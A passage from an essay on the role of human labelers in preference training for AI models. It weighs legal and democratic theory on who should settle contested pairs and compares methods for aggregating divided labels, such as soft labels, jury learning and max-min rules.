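Under extension, labelers answer as they think the designers would if the designers had time to read every pair. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they answered labelers' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. The label only predicts the designers' answer, so if they read the pair and disagree, they have no reason to keep it.

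When a label is treated as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to believe something, so ignoring it would be irrational. The label may be evidence about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 project in the evidence category because its researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But they also let labelers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, which would fit the authority category almost as well.

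If a label has authority, it gives the designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone labeler could have this authority. He thinks a group could have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by them. Governments do something similar when they create an independent agency and then don't interfere with it. Coyne compares a labeler group of this kind to a "mini-legislature".

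| Role | Why the label counts | Whom to choose | May designers overrule it? | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It predicts the designers' answer | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, whenever they disagree | Some labelers copied badly |
| Evidence about a fact | The labeler is likely to be right | People who know the subject | Yes, with better evidence | Somebody is wrong |
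| Evidence about a community | The labeler belongs to the community or knows it well | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Yes, with better data on the community | The community is divided |
| Authority | The group has a right to decide | A random, representative group | No, within agreed limits | People want different things |

The usual quality checks don't suit every role a labeler can have. Gold labels written by the designers test whether labelers judge as the designers would. High agreement among labelers is a good sign if their job is to match the designers or report a fact, but labelers who are a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

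Targeted labeling makes it especially hard to claim that a labeler's answer has authority. If a developer buys one new label for each pair in the queue, no group has considered any particular pair. The claim would have to rest on the labeler pool as a whole, and on the reward model combining its answers fairly.

### Six labels against four

Suppose ten people label the earlier pair about physically disciplining a pet, in which one response answered the question and the other refused. Six prefer the refusal and four prefer the answer.

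If the labels are extensions of the designers' view, the six-to-four split reflects labelers' errors in applying that view. Suppose each labeler independently matches the designers' view 80 percent of the time, and the designers were equally likely to favor either response beforehand. Each label then multiplies the odds in favor of its response by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Four labels on each side cancel, and the remaining two give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, that the designers would choose the refusal. But a designer who reads the pair and prefers the answer can overrule all ten labelers.

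The labels might instead be evidence about a fact, such as whether a particular punishment injures a dog. If each labeler is right 60 percent of the time, the two extra labels give odds of only 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69 percent. A veterinarian's opinion could easily outweigh them.

If the labels are evidence about what the public thinks, the six-to-four split is a measurement of public opinion, and the four dissenting labels are as much a part of it as the other six. The best estimate is that 60 percent of people prefer the refusal, but with ten labelers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. The developer would need about 370 labelers to estimate it to within 5 points.

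If the ten people have authority, the refusal wins by six votes to four. The four who lost need not have been wrong about anything. If the public splits 60 to 40 in favor of refusing, a random panel of ten would still vote for answering about 17 percent of the time and tie about 20 percent of the time. A pollster would call a vote for answering an error, but from a panel with authority it would be a valid decision, just as a jury's verdict is valid even if another jury would have disagreed.

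The ten may not have answered the same question. Coyne gives examples of wording that points toward each role: "Which best fits company policy?", whether most people would find a response offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it at all. Someone who sees nothing wrong with smacking a dog might choose the refusal when asked about company policy or popular opinion, but choose the answer when asked to vote. OpenAI told its labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, a mixture of copies, reports and votes, and suspects it partly explains why labelers so often disagree.

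### Which role suits which question

To choose a role, Coyne asks what could make an answer correct:

- If a standard exists apart from anyone's view, as with the accuracy of a dose, labels are evidence about that standard.
- If a community's views create the standard, as with offensiveness, labels are evidence about the community.
- If reasonable people persistently disagree and neither kind of standard settles the question, labels can't be evidence. Either the designers decide, through extension, or the public does, through authority.

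In the third case, Coyne argues that a company's interest in how its product talks to people favors extension, as does accountability, because the company then has nobody else to blame. Democratic legitimacy favors authority. He concludes that designers may decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because other people have no claim to a say in them. On political controversies, he thinks companies should seek binding input from the public.

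This gives the public a smaller role than talk of "human values" might suggest. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, labelers divided mostly over length, format and taste. On Coyne's view, designers may decide those questions, perhaps after finding out what customers like. Questions about refusing a request are better candidates for public authority, but they accounted for a minority of the diverging pairs in both datasets. The two kinds of question can overlap, though. A short answer about a disputed war has to leave out somebody's account of it, so a preference about length can have political effects.

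Somebody also has to decide which kind of question a pair raises. One of Coyne's examples of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The election had a winner, so under his test labels seem to count as evidence. He still recommends authority, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is reasonable if whether to answer is a separate question from what the answer is. But a developer could describe many pairs either way, and the description determines who gets to decide.

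The same difficulty returns when a developer combines the answers. Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate qualities, each with its own labelers and checks. For the frightened patient, doctors would score accuracy and patients would score reassurance. The developer would still have to choose how much each score counts, and in that example the choice determined which response won. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting and that the developer can apply the same test to the weights. Eventually, however, somebody has to choose without a further test, and it will be the company's designers unless the company gives that choice to someone else.

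### Copies presented as votes

Labels could both be evidence and carry authority, as a jury's verdict does. We have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random, an idea Coyne takes from the political philosopher David Estlund. Treating labels as an extension of the designers' opinion usually conflicts with treating them as evidence of the facts, because the opinion and the facts can differ. The two roles are compatible only if the designers aim to follow the facts or the community.

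Coyne calls the combination of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Labelers have authority because they represent the public independently of the designers. Picking people who agree with the designers, training them on the designers' worked examples and overruling them when they differ all remove that independence.

This is right about any single question, but a company could divide the questions between itself and the public. It could rule out instructions for making weapons and let a public panel decide everything within that limit, much as a constitution limits a legislature. It could also dismiss labelers who don't read the responses, since checking for attention need not favor any opinion. Screening for agreement, however, can favor one. In the earlier example with two groups of candidates, a 75 percent cutoff on the queue turned a 60–40 split into an 80–20 one. A developer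 who then announced that the public had decided would mostly be reporting the effect of its own screening.

Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution. It matters because it lets a company appear to have passed on responsibility that it still has. When a model causes harm, the company can describe the labelers' answers as evidence from experts it had good reason to trust, or as authoritative decisions by representatives it had no right to overrule, even though it kept control of the answers. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham.

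Sam Altman said he was most nervous about the bias of the human raters. His remark is consistent with extension, where a biased rater is someone who copies badly. But a listener could take it to mean that the raters had been making the decisions, although OpenAI had instructed and screened them. This shows that the public can't tell who is responsible for a model's norms unless the company says what its labelers were there to do. The remark isn't evidence that anyone meant to shift blame.

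### Hart, Dworkin and the scorer

Coyne's test depends on whether a contested question has an answer. Legal philosophers have argued about a similar issue for decades, because judges also have to decide cases that the rules don't seem to settle.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may be unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argued that general rules always have such borderline cases, and that a judge who faces one has discretion. The judge should choose sensibly and give reasons, but is adding to the law rather than discovering what it already required.

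Ronald Dworkin argued in "Hard Cases" (1975) that when no rule settles a case, a judge still has to work out which side has a right to win. The judge looks for the principles that best fit and justify existing law, and applies them to the new case. Dworkin imagined a judge with superhuman abilities, Hercules, who could do this perfectly. Real judges will disagree and can't prove their conclusions, but Dworkin did not think this showed that hard cases have no right answer.

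Ronald Dworkin's "Hard Cases" gives an example from chess. Suppose a tournament rule makes a player forfeit for "unreasonably" annoying an opponent, and a grandmaster keeps smiling at his opponent to unnerve him. The referee can't look up whether smiling counts, but isn't free to decide on a whim either, and has to consider what kind of contest chess is and whether psychological pressure belongs in it. A labeler deciding whether a sarcastic reply is "harmful" is in much the same position.

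Buyl and colleagues take their idea of discretion from this debate. They adopt Dworkin's point that principles, unlike rules, have a "dimension of weight." A rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle can apply and still lose to a more important one. But they conclude that labelers have discretion whenever principles conflict, which is closer to Hart's view. For Dworkin, the judge has to weigh the conflicting principles and can do so well or badly.

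If Hart's view carries over to labeling, a label on a hard case is a choice, and the developer needs to explain why this person was entitled to make it. The label is instead a finding if Dworkin's view carries over, and the developer needs to explain why this person was likely to get it right. A six-to-four split is consistent with both views, because we would expect one if no answer existed and also if an answer existed but was hard to find.

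But the parallel has limits. Hart claimed that the law can run out, not that morality can, so someone might agree that a company's principles leave a pair open and still believe that one response is morally better. Dworkin's judge has centuries of reasoned decisions to interpret, while a labeler has at most a guide and a list of principles that may contradict each other. Labels come without reasons, so they don't build up into anything like case law. A follower of Dworkin could therefore doubt that a company's list contains right answers to its hard cases.

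Hart also used two games to distinguish having the final say from determining what is correct. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. In a game Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says. Labelers with authority could be either kind of scorer. People who believe a moral question has a right answer can still agree to let a panel settle it, because the developer has to train the model on some answer.

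### If moral questions have answers, and if they don't

Coyne calls the choice among roles "effectively a metaethical question", one about the nature of moral truth. Moral realists, relativists and constructivists would reach different conclusions about the pair on disciplining a pet.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If hitting animals is wrong in this sense, labels are evidence about that fact, and either the six or the four are mistaken. A majority is good evidence only if labelers are independent and right more often than not. Adding labelers makes the majority more reliable if each is right 60 percent of the time, but more likely to be wrong if a shared prejudice lowers that to 40 percent. A realist would therefore prefer better labelers to more labelers, but nobody has gold labels for identifying the better ones. Without them, a realist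 might accept a vote as a fair way to proceed while everyone remains uncertain.

A moral relativist holds that whether a moral claim is true depends on the standards of some community. On this view, labels measure a community's standards, and the developer has to say which community's. If the six come from places where people regard hitting a dog as cruelty and the four from places where it is ordinary training, each group may be right by its own standards. Pooling their labels produces a 60–40 result that describes neither community. A relativist would object less to the disagreement than to using one reward model for both groups.

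A constructivist thinks that correct moral answers are the ones people would reach through a suitable procedure, such as reasoning together on fair terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes two readings of Rousseau's general will. On the epistemic reading, a well-run democratic vote tracks an independent truth about the common good. On the constitutive reading, the outcome is the general will because a properly organized procedure produced it. A constructivist who accepts something like the constitutive reading could hold that labels help make an answer right.

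Not every procedure would qualify, though. Ten strangers have not reasoned together if each spends a minute on a pair, hears no reasons from the others and doesn't know how the company will use the answers. Many constructivists would also say the right procedure is idealized, so actual votes would only be evidence of what people would agree to under better conditions. Even the theory most favorable to labelers' authority therefore requires more of the labeling process than a targeted queue normally provides.

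None of these views calls for treating one label from one person as final, so a developer who isn't sure which view is correct can still rule that out, at least for important questions.

### An argument about persistent losers

If a developer claims authority for its labelers and lets the majority decide each pair, it needs a reason why the losing side should accept the result. Coyne, citing the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, mentions the common argument that when people vote on many issues, those who lose on one have other chances to be in the majority.

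Targeting may weaken this reason. Neither Coyne nor the political philosophers below make the following argument, though their work suggests it:

1. Majority rule is fair to the losing side partly because its members can expect to win on other questions.
2. Targeting leaves out many of the questions on which nearly everyone agrees.
3. If the same people keep losing on the questions that remain, they rarely win anything in the queue.
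4. The majority's claim to decide those questions is therefore weaker than its claim to decide a broader range.

Suppose the majority's answer always wins in the example with 10,000 pairs, where targeting raised the contested share from 30 to 77 percent. The same 40 percent of people could be in the minority on every contested pair, or the minority could change from pair to pair, so that each person is in it on a different 40 percent of those pairs.

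| Person | Own choice wins, whole dataset | Own choice wins, queue |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a fixed majority | 96.5% | 98.9% |
| Member of a fixed minority | 66.5% | 21.5% |
| Anyone, if divisions cross-cut | 84.5% | 67.9% |

Targeting reduces the share of pairs that minority labelers win from two thirds to about one in five if the same people are in the minority on every contested pair, but everyone still wins about two thirds of the time if the minority changes from pair to pair. Each contested pair splits 60 to 40 in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart without knowing which labels came from the same person.

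The conflict rule can also be unfair to labelers in the minority. If the reward model always predicts the majority's view, only the minority's labels on contested pairs go back for relabeling.

Several philosophers think that losing persistently is a serious complaint in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in publicly treating citizens as equals. A group that always loses isn't treated as equal, even if the majority means well, because the two sides never agree on what good treatment is. Christiano thinks this undermines democratic authority, at least over the minority, rather than merely giving the minority a competing reason that the majority's claim might outweigh.

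In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality. People in a persistent majority have what he calls the power of numbers, because others are disposed to support whatever they support. He concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federal systems that protect smaller groups.

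Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that this describes a difference in individual power. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 Black voters who always vote against it. If one white voter changed sides, the others would still vote for white supremacy, so that voter has practically no more influence than a Black voter. They compare the white voter to a man who prays for rain only when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

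They don't deny that the Black voters have a grievance. They suggest that it may lie in never getting what they want, in the oppressive policies that result, or in the greater power of white voters as a group. The difference matters for labeling, because a grievance about unsatisfied preferences extends to people who always lose on the length of answers, while one about oppression covers only pairs where the winning answer does someone real harm.

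### Replies to the argument

The most damaging reply is that labelers probably do divide differently on different questions, so someone who loses on bullet points may well win on tone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits predicted individual labels poorly, and Ali and colleagues found that women disagreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did. But much of this research covers safety and toxicity, and a fixed minority could exist without matching any demographic group. A developer could test for one by giving the same labelers many contested pairs and checking whether the same people keep losing together.

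Such a minority might not have a strong claim anyway. Ingham and Kolodny report that Abizadeh defines persistent minorities by social position, such as language, ethnicity, race or class, not by opinion. He thinks it would be absurd to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being outnumbered. People who dislike long answers would presumably get nothing either. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that his theory can justify this restriction, since a party whose members always vote together can lose just as reliably as an ethnic group. Still, his intuition is hard to dismiss, and it limits the argument to pairs where a social group with a history of mistreatment keeps losing on something that matters to it.

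Another reply is that the agreed pairs, already settled by AI judges or earlier labelers, usually stay in the training data and still affect the reward model. The right figure for the fixed minority would then be 66.5 percent, not 21.5. This is a good answer to anyone who looks only at the queue, but the majority gives up nothing on pairs where everyone agrees. The Black voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example would have the same complaint even if all three million people also agreed about where to put stop signs. Cross-cutting divisions answer the complaint better, because then everyone sometimes wins against opposition.

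A developer could also reply that it never gave labelers authority, so their majority has no claim that could be weakened. This is probably true of current practice, since few labeler pools are representative and companies seldom agree to be bound by labelers' answers. The argument applies only to developers who defend their models' behavior by saying that the public chose it. A developer who denies that labelers have authority needs another defense for the answers its model learned.

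The comparison with voters is also loose, because citizens live under the laws they vote on, while labelers do a job that mostly affects users. Any complaint therefore belongs mainly to users who share the losing labelers' views. Those users can try another chatbot, so their complaint is stronger if competing companies train on similar labels and leave them no real alternative.

### Deciding openly, or asking the public

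If labelers have no authority, the designers make the decisions, and there is a reasonable case for letting them do so openly. This keeps responsibility in one place. Coyne notes that evidence and authority both spread responsibility, which could leave nobody answerable when a model causes harm. Companies also have a stake in their products' output. Finally, written rules are easier to criticize. Anyone can object to the BeaverTails rule about demonstrations because its makers published it, but the same judgment would be much harder to find if it were spread over thousands of individual labels.

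Razeghi points out that legal systems tolerate discretion only when it is structured, justified and open to review. Judges publish opinions, and he suggests that whoever interprets a model's principles should record why one principle overrode another. Buyl and colleagues explain that this may matter more for AI than for courts, because legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time to correct them. A model can repeat one labeling decision across millions of conversations as soon as the company deploys it.

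Openness doesn't give the designers a right to decide for everyone, though. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism, because it gives a small and arbitrary group power over matters that affect the public. The case for extension is also weaker while companies disclose so little about their labeling. If a designer decides privately and describes the result as human feedback, the public has no input and no way to hold the designer accountable.

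Many people want to "democratize" AI, but they mean different things by it. According to an essay published by New Global Politics, the technology industry uses the word to mean widening access to AI or spreading its benefits, whereas democracy is at its core a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions. Neither wider access nor shared benefits gives the public such a procedure. Paying people around the world to label responses doesn't either, if the company chooses the questions and may discard the answers.

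*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich argues that calls for wider participation rest on weak grounds, duplicate existing ways of governing technology and use up resources. His argument has some force for targeted labeling. Asking 370 people about every contested pair would cost hundreds of times as much as asking one, and most of those pairs concern matters like length and format, where it is hard to see why a company's choice would be illegitimate. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic. For chatbots, that could mean an accountable regulator setting limits on what companies may decide, instead of a public panel comparing responses.

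In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks, and rebutting these arguments does not show that the public should decide any particular question.

The public could also choose the principles and leave individual pairs to someone else, as in Collective Constitutional AI. A representative group needs to meet only once to draft a list, which addresses much of the worry about cost. Coyne describes the AI judge that applies such a list as extending the group's judgment instead of the designers'. But a list can leave many pairs undecided, and the group's authority covers only what it decided. When principles conflict on a pair, the AI judge has to prioritize one of them without a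 vote from the group.

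## Ways of combining divided judgments

The developer has to turn the labels for a contested pair into something a reward model can learn from, no matter who has the right to settle it. Every sensible method of combining labels gives the same result when labelers agree, but the choice of method can determine which response wins when they disagree.

Suppose ten people compare responses X and Y. Seven belong to group A and three to group B. The groups could differ in nationality, politics or taste for short answers. Six members of group A prefer X and one prefers Y, while all three members of group B prefer Y.

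| Rule | What training receives | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | X is better | X |
| Soft label | 60% for X | X, narrowly |
| Equal weight for each group | 43% for X | Y |
| Most support in the least satisfied group | 0% for X, 14% for Y | Y |
| Jury with eight seats for A and four for B | 57% for X | X |
| Jury with six seats for each | 43% for X | Y |
| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Depends on the other pairs |

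### Majority labels and soft labels

A majority vote records that X won and discards the four labels for Y. This makes sense if one response is right and most labelers can tell, or if the people who lose a vote have no further claim. But a 6–4 split then looks unanimous, so the reward model may learn to favor X strongly. With a small panel, the result also depends on who is asked. If the developer asks three of the ten people at random, Y wins a third of the time.

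A soft label records the share of labelers who chose each response, here 0.6 for X. The training penalty becomes −0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a labeler picks X. The penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training on all ten labels separately has the same effect, and with both methods every labeler has equal influence on the score.

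The language model may still almost always write the response the majority prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the last step of training. The ideal model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the model was equally likely to write X or Y before this step, it might write X 60 percent of the time with β = 1, but the same scores would make it write X 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1. A soft label therefore protects the minority only if the penalty is strong enough.

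Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, raise a different objection, that a developer making a decision needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. A soft label of 0.6 would be the same whether the four people who chose Y came mostly from one group or from both groups in proportion.

Developers who collect only one label per pair can't see how annotators would split. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated the split by having Llama 3 70B answer each comparison ten times. The split in its answers set a margin, which controls how far apart training pushes the reward model's scores for the two responses. A unanimous result gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 split gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0.

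In a test on 150 pairs, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with only one. Human opinion was itself an estimate, based on three people's guesses of how many people out of ten would prefer each response.

The method lets an AI judge influence how much each human label counts. The margin depends only on how much the judge's ten answers agree with each other, not on which response they favor. If all ten contradict the human label, training still pushes the scores firmly apart in favor of the response the human chose. Ten answers from one model are also a poor substitute for ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that such answers could misrepresent groups of users.

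### Predicting a spread of opinion

A Bradley–Terry model can predict the same 60 percent preference for a pair of responses that divides people sharply and for a pair that hardly anybody cares about. Zhang and colleagues designed reward models that can distinguish the two cases. One version predicts an average score for each response and how much labelers' scores will vary around it, so the difference between two responses' scores also has an average and a spread. The researchers counted a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

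If the average difference is 0.5 in favor of X, with a standard deviation of 2, about 60 percent of labelers lean toward X, including 31 percent who significantly prefer it, while 16 percent significantly prefer Y. If the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5, about 60 percent still lean toward X, but two thirds of labelers call it a tie and almost nobody has a significant preference.

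Ordinary reward models were no better than chance at ranking sharply divided pairs as more divisive than others. Measured by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, the new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref, compared with 0.46 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many labelers will give a response each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best single-score model. The new models were about as accurate as the old ones at predicting which response a labeler would choose, at 66 percent.

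A predictor with an AUROC of 0.65 still gets the order wrong about one time in three. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more labelers, but not for changing or deleting labels automatically. Someone also has to decide how to use a predicted spread. A developer who lowers a response's score when the predicted spread is wide will favor responses that few people hate over responses that many people love, which gives more influence to whoever dislikes a response most.

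### Choosing whose votes count

A developer can also model each labeler separately and combine the predicted answers. Davani and colleagues did this with 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had checked for hate speech. Their model had one output per labeler and took a majority vote among the outputs. It predicted the labelers' actual majority vote slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3, and took only about 9 percent longer to train.

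The method needs many labels from each person. On a second dataset, in which 82 people labeled emotions, it did worse than the ordinary model on four of six emotions, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped. Some of the 82 had supplied fewer than 100 labels. Among the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method did better on four of the six emotions.

Because this approach keeps labelers separate, a developer can change the voting rule without buying new labels. In jury learning, for example, the developer decides how many seats each group gets. The system fills those seats with labelers from the dataset and predicts how each would vote on a new item. It repeats this with many juries and combines their verdicts.

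Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Compared with juries that matched the makeup of the dataset's labelers, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people. This changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments.

In the ten-labeler example, a juror from group A votes for X with probability 6/7, and a juror from group B always votes for Y. A jury of twelve with seven members from group A splits evenly on average. One more seat for group A makes X the likely winner and one fewer makes it Y, so the person who allocates the seats has the most influence.

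Gordon and colleagues reply that developers already make this choice when they recruit labelers and take a majority vote, usually without noticing. Their system can also show the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. These are good reasons to choose a jury explicitly rather than by accident. But unlike real jurors, the labelers never see the case, hear each other's reasons or learn how the system predicted they would vote. In the example, the system would have to predict all of group B's votes using what it had learned from three people.

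### Equal weight for groups

The simplest way to protect a small group is to average support across groups instead of across people. Group A gives X 86 percent support and group B gives it none, so X gets 43 percent and Y wins. Each label from group B then counts 2.3 times as much as one from group A. This extra weight may be fair if the developer recruited too few members of group B, or if the question affects them more.

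The result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose group A contains two communities, one of four people who all prefer X and another of three people, two of whom prefer X. If the developer treats these communities as separate groups, support for X in the three groups is 100, 67 and 0 percent, with an average of 56 percent. X now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. One person's choice can also change the result. With the original two groups, X would win with 60 percent if one member of group B had chosen it. As Shirali and colleagues argue, weighing people unequally needs a strong justification.

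### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort labels into groups with similar preferences, without requiring demographic data, and train a reward model for each group. They then train the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

They motivate this with a theorem showing that the minimum mismatch between a single reward model for everyone and a group's own preferences grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In their demonstration with movie reviews, most of the simulated labelers wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A small language model trained with a single reward became very positive and ignored conciseness.

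In the example, X has no support in group B, while Y has 14 percent support in group A, so Y wins. The objection is that group size no longer matters, since Y would still win if group A had 700 members and 600 of them preferred X. A group that unanimously rejects one response can block it whenever the other response has some support in every group.

However, a language model can vary its answers. If it writes X half the time and Y half the time, each group gets the response it prefers half the time. This is better for the less satisfied group than always writing Y, so under the rule the model should choose between them at random. That might be acceptable for an answer's length, but it would be a strange way to decide whether to refuse a dangerous request.

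*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a voting rule that uses chance more sparingly. The rule chooses a response at random when majorities contradict one another, such as when most people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. With only two responses, it always picks the majority's choice.

Shirali and colleagues have a more technical objection to protecting the worst-off group. Comparisons show the differences between a group's scores but not their level. Suppose group A scores X at 3 and Y at 1, while group B scores X at 0 and Y at 3. The lowest score is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y wins. If we add 5 to both of group B's scores, the Bradley–Terry formula still predicts the same choices, but the lowest score is now 3 for X and 1 for Y, so X wins. The winner therefore depends on the level of the groups' scores, which the labels can't determine. They prove that, under mild conditions,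 only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem.

Percentages of support, as in the table, also avoid the problem because they share a common scale. But they give a weak preference as much weight as a strong one.

### What ordinary training rewards

Shirali and colleagues favor the average of everyone's scores, which reflects how strongly people feel. Ordinary preference training doesn't maximize this average when people's preferences differ. With enough data, it instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random labeler prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

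The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of three responses is best, and neither group picks the third. Raising the third response's frequency from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Targeting changes which comparisons enter the data, so it could presumably change the winner in the same way, even if every labeler answers carefully and honestly.

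In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large one strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Ordinary training ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average score. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off group would also choose medium summaries and might call them a fair compromise.

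Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't learn people's average preference from anonymous labels. Developers have to know which labels came from the same person or type of user. Pairing each label with just one other from the same person allows an approximate correction, so even these minimal records are useful.

An exact correction is possible when every type of user labels every pair. But methods that train the language model directly on the labels can then use only the pairs on which all the types agree, and targeting contested pairs leaves fewer of these. To use the rest of the data, the developer has to train separate reward models for different users, which costs more.

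### Discussion and adjudication

Labelers can also discuss a pair before they vote. This assumes that some of them overlooked something or would respond to other people's reasons. If group B persuades two of the people who prefer X, Y wins 6–4. But if two members of group B give in to the larger group, X wins 8–2. Discussion gives more influence to people who argue well or to whom others defer.

Discussion can also produce an option that nobody was voting on. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which a language model combined people's written views on divisive political issues into statements that helped small groups find common ground. For a preference pair, the equivalent would be a third response that both groups of labelers accept.

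Adjudication is quicker, because one expert or senior labeler decides. It assumes that this person knows better than the ten labelers who disagreed with each other, or has the right to overrule them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* suggests borrowing from courts, which issue a binding majority ruling but also record the dissents. A developer could train on X and keep the four labels for Y with the reasons for them. This record would help anyone who later reconsidered the decision, though it wouldn't change what the model learns now.

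### Dropping disputed pairs

A reward model can still favor one side of a contested pair when such pairs are left out of its training data, as they were in HelpSteer2's original release. Users will still send similar prompts, and the model will score the answers. If the longer response usually won among the pairs that people agreed on, the model will probably favor the longer response in contested cases too, although nobody decided that it should.

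Dropping contested pairs favors whatever view the model generalizes from the rest of the data. Group B can influence the model only where it agrees with group A. The policy is especially wasteful under targeting, because the developer pays for labels on contested pairs and then discards them.

Dropping disputed items is easier to justify in evaluation, because a benchmark can leave a question out while a chatbot has to respond in some way. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use an AI judge, so that models don't lose points for taking one of several reasonable approaches.

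### More pairs or more labels per pair

Most of these rules need several labels per pair, or at least several labels from each person, which conflicts with the reason for targeting. With 3,000 labels, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once or 300 pairs ten times. Labeling more pairs exposes the reward model to more topics and kinds of response. If many pairs are alike, the model can also learn from single labels how preferences divide, for example that about 60 percent of people prefer longer answers.

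A single label per pair can't show which pairs are contested, though. If a developer buys five labels for each pair, all five will agree 77 percent of the time when annotators split 95 to 5 on the pair, but only 9 percent of the time when they split 60 to 40.

Research on evaluation data shows that the best balance between the number of items and the number of labels per item depends on the goal. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests comparing two AI models, using disagreement patterns from five real sets of labels. One model's answers followed the same distribution as people's, and the other's departed from it. The researchers varied both numbers to see when a test would reliably detect the difference.

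*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that when models were scored against the majority's answer, more items generally helped more than more labels per item. When models were scored against the full spread of answers, more labels per item worked better. About 1,000 labels in total were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. The paper concludes that the usual one to five labels per item are often too few.

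By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many twice. The two results are compatible, because ranking systems doesn't require knowing how people divide on any particular document, and a second label reveals little about that anyway.

Learning how opinions are spread takes more labels. In *Learning to vary* (2025), researchers trained a language model to match the variety of words that people chose to continue a text. Its performance improved little beyond 16 answers per text. When an evaluation accounts for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item can be much higher. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), it rose from 40 to 100 on DICES for one measure, and from 9 to 20 on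 a toxicity dataset. None of these studies involved training a reward model, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

Collecting more labels may be affordable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each human-labeled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, and its team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, ten labels for each of the 1,550 pairs in the earlier queue would cost about $1,600 to $10,900 and take five to eight weeks, though specialists would cost far more.

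A developer could buy about half as many labels by getting two fresh labels for every pair and eight more only when those two differ. In the queue of 350 clear and 1,200 contested pairs, about 33 clear and 576 contested pairs would get extra labels, for a total of about 8,000 labels instead of 15,500. But the first two labelers would agree on the other 624 contested pairs, so the developer would not learn that those pairs are contested.

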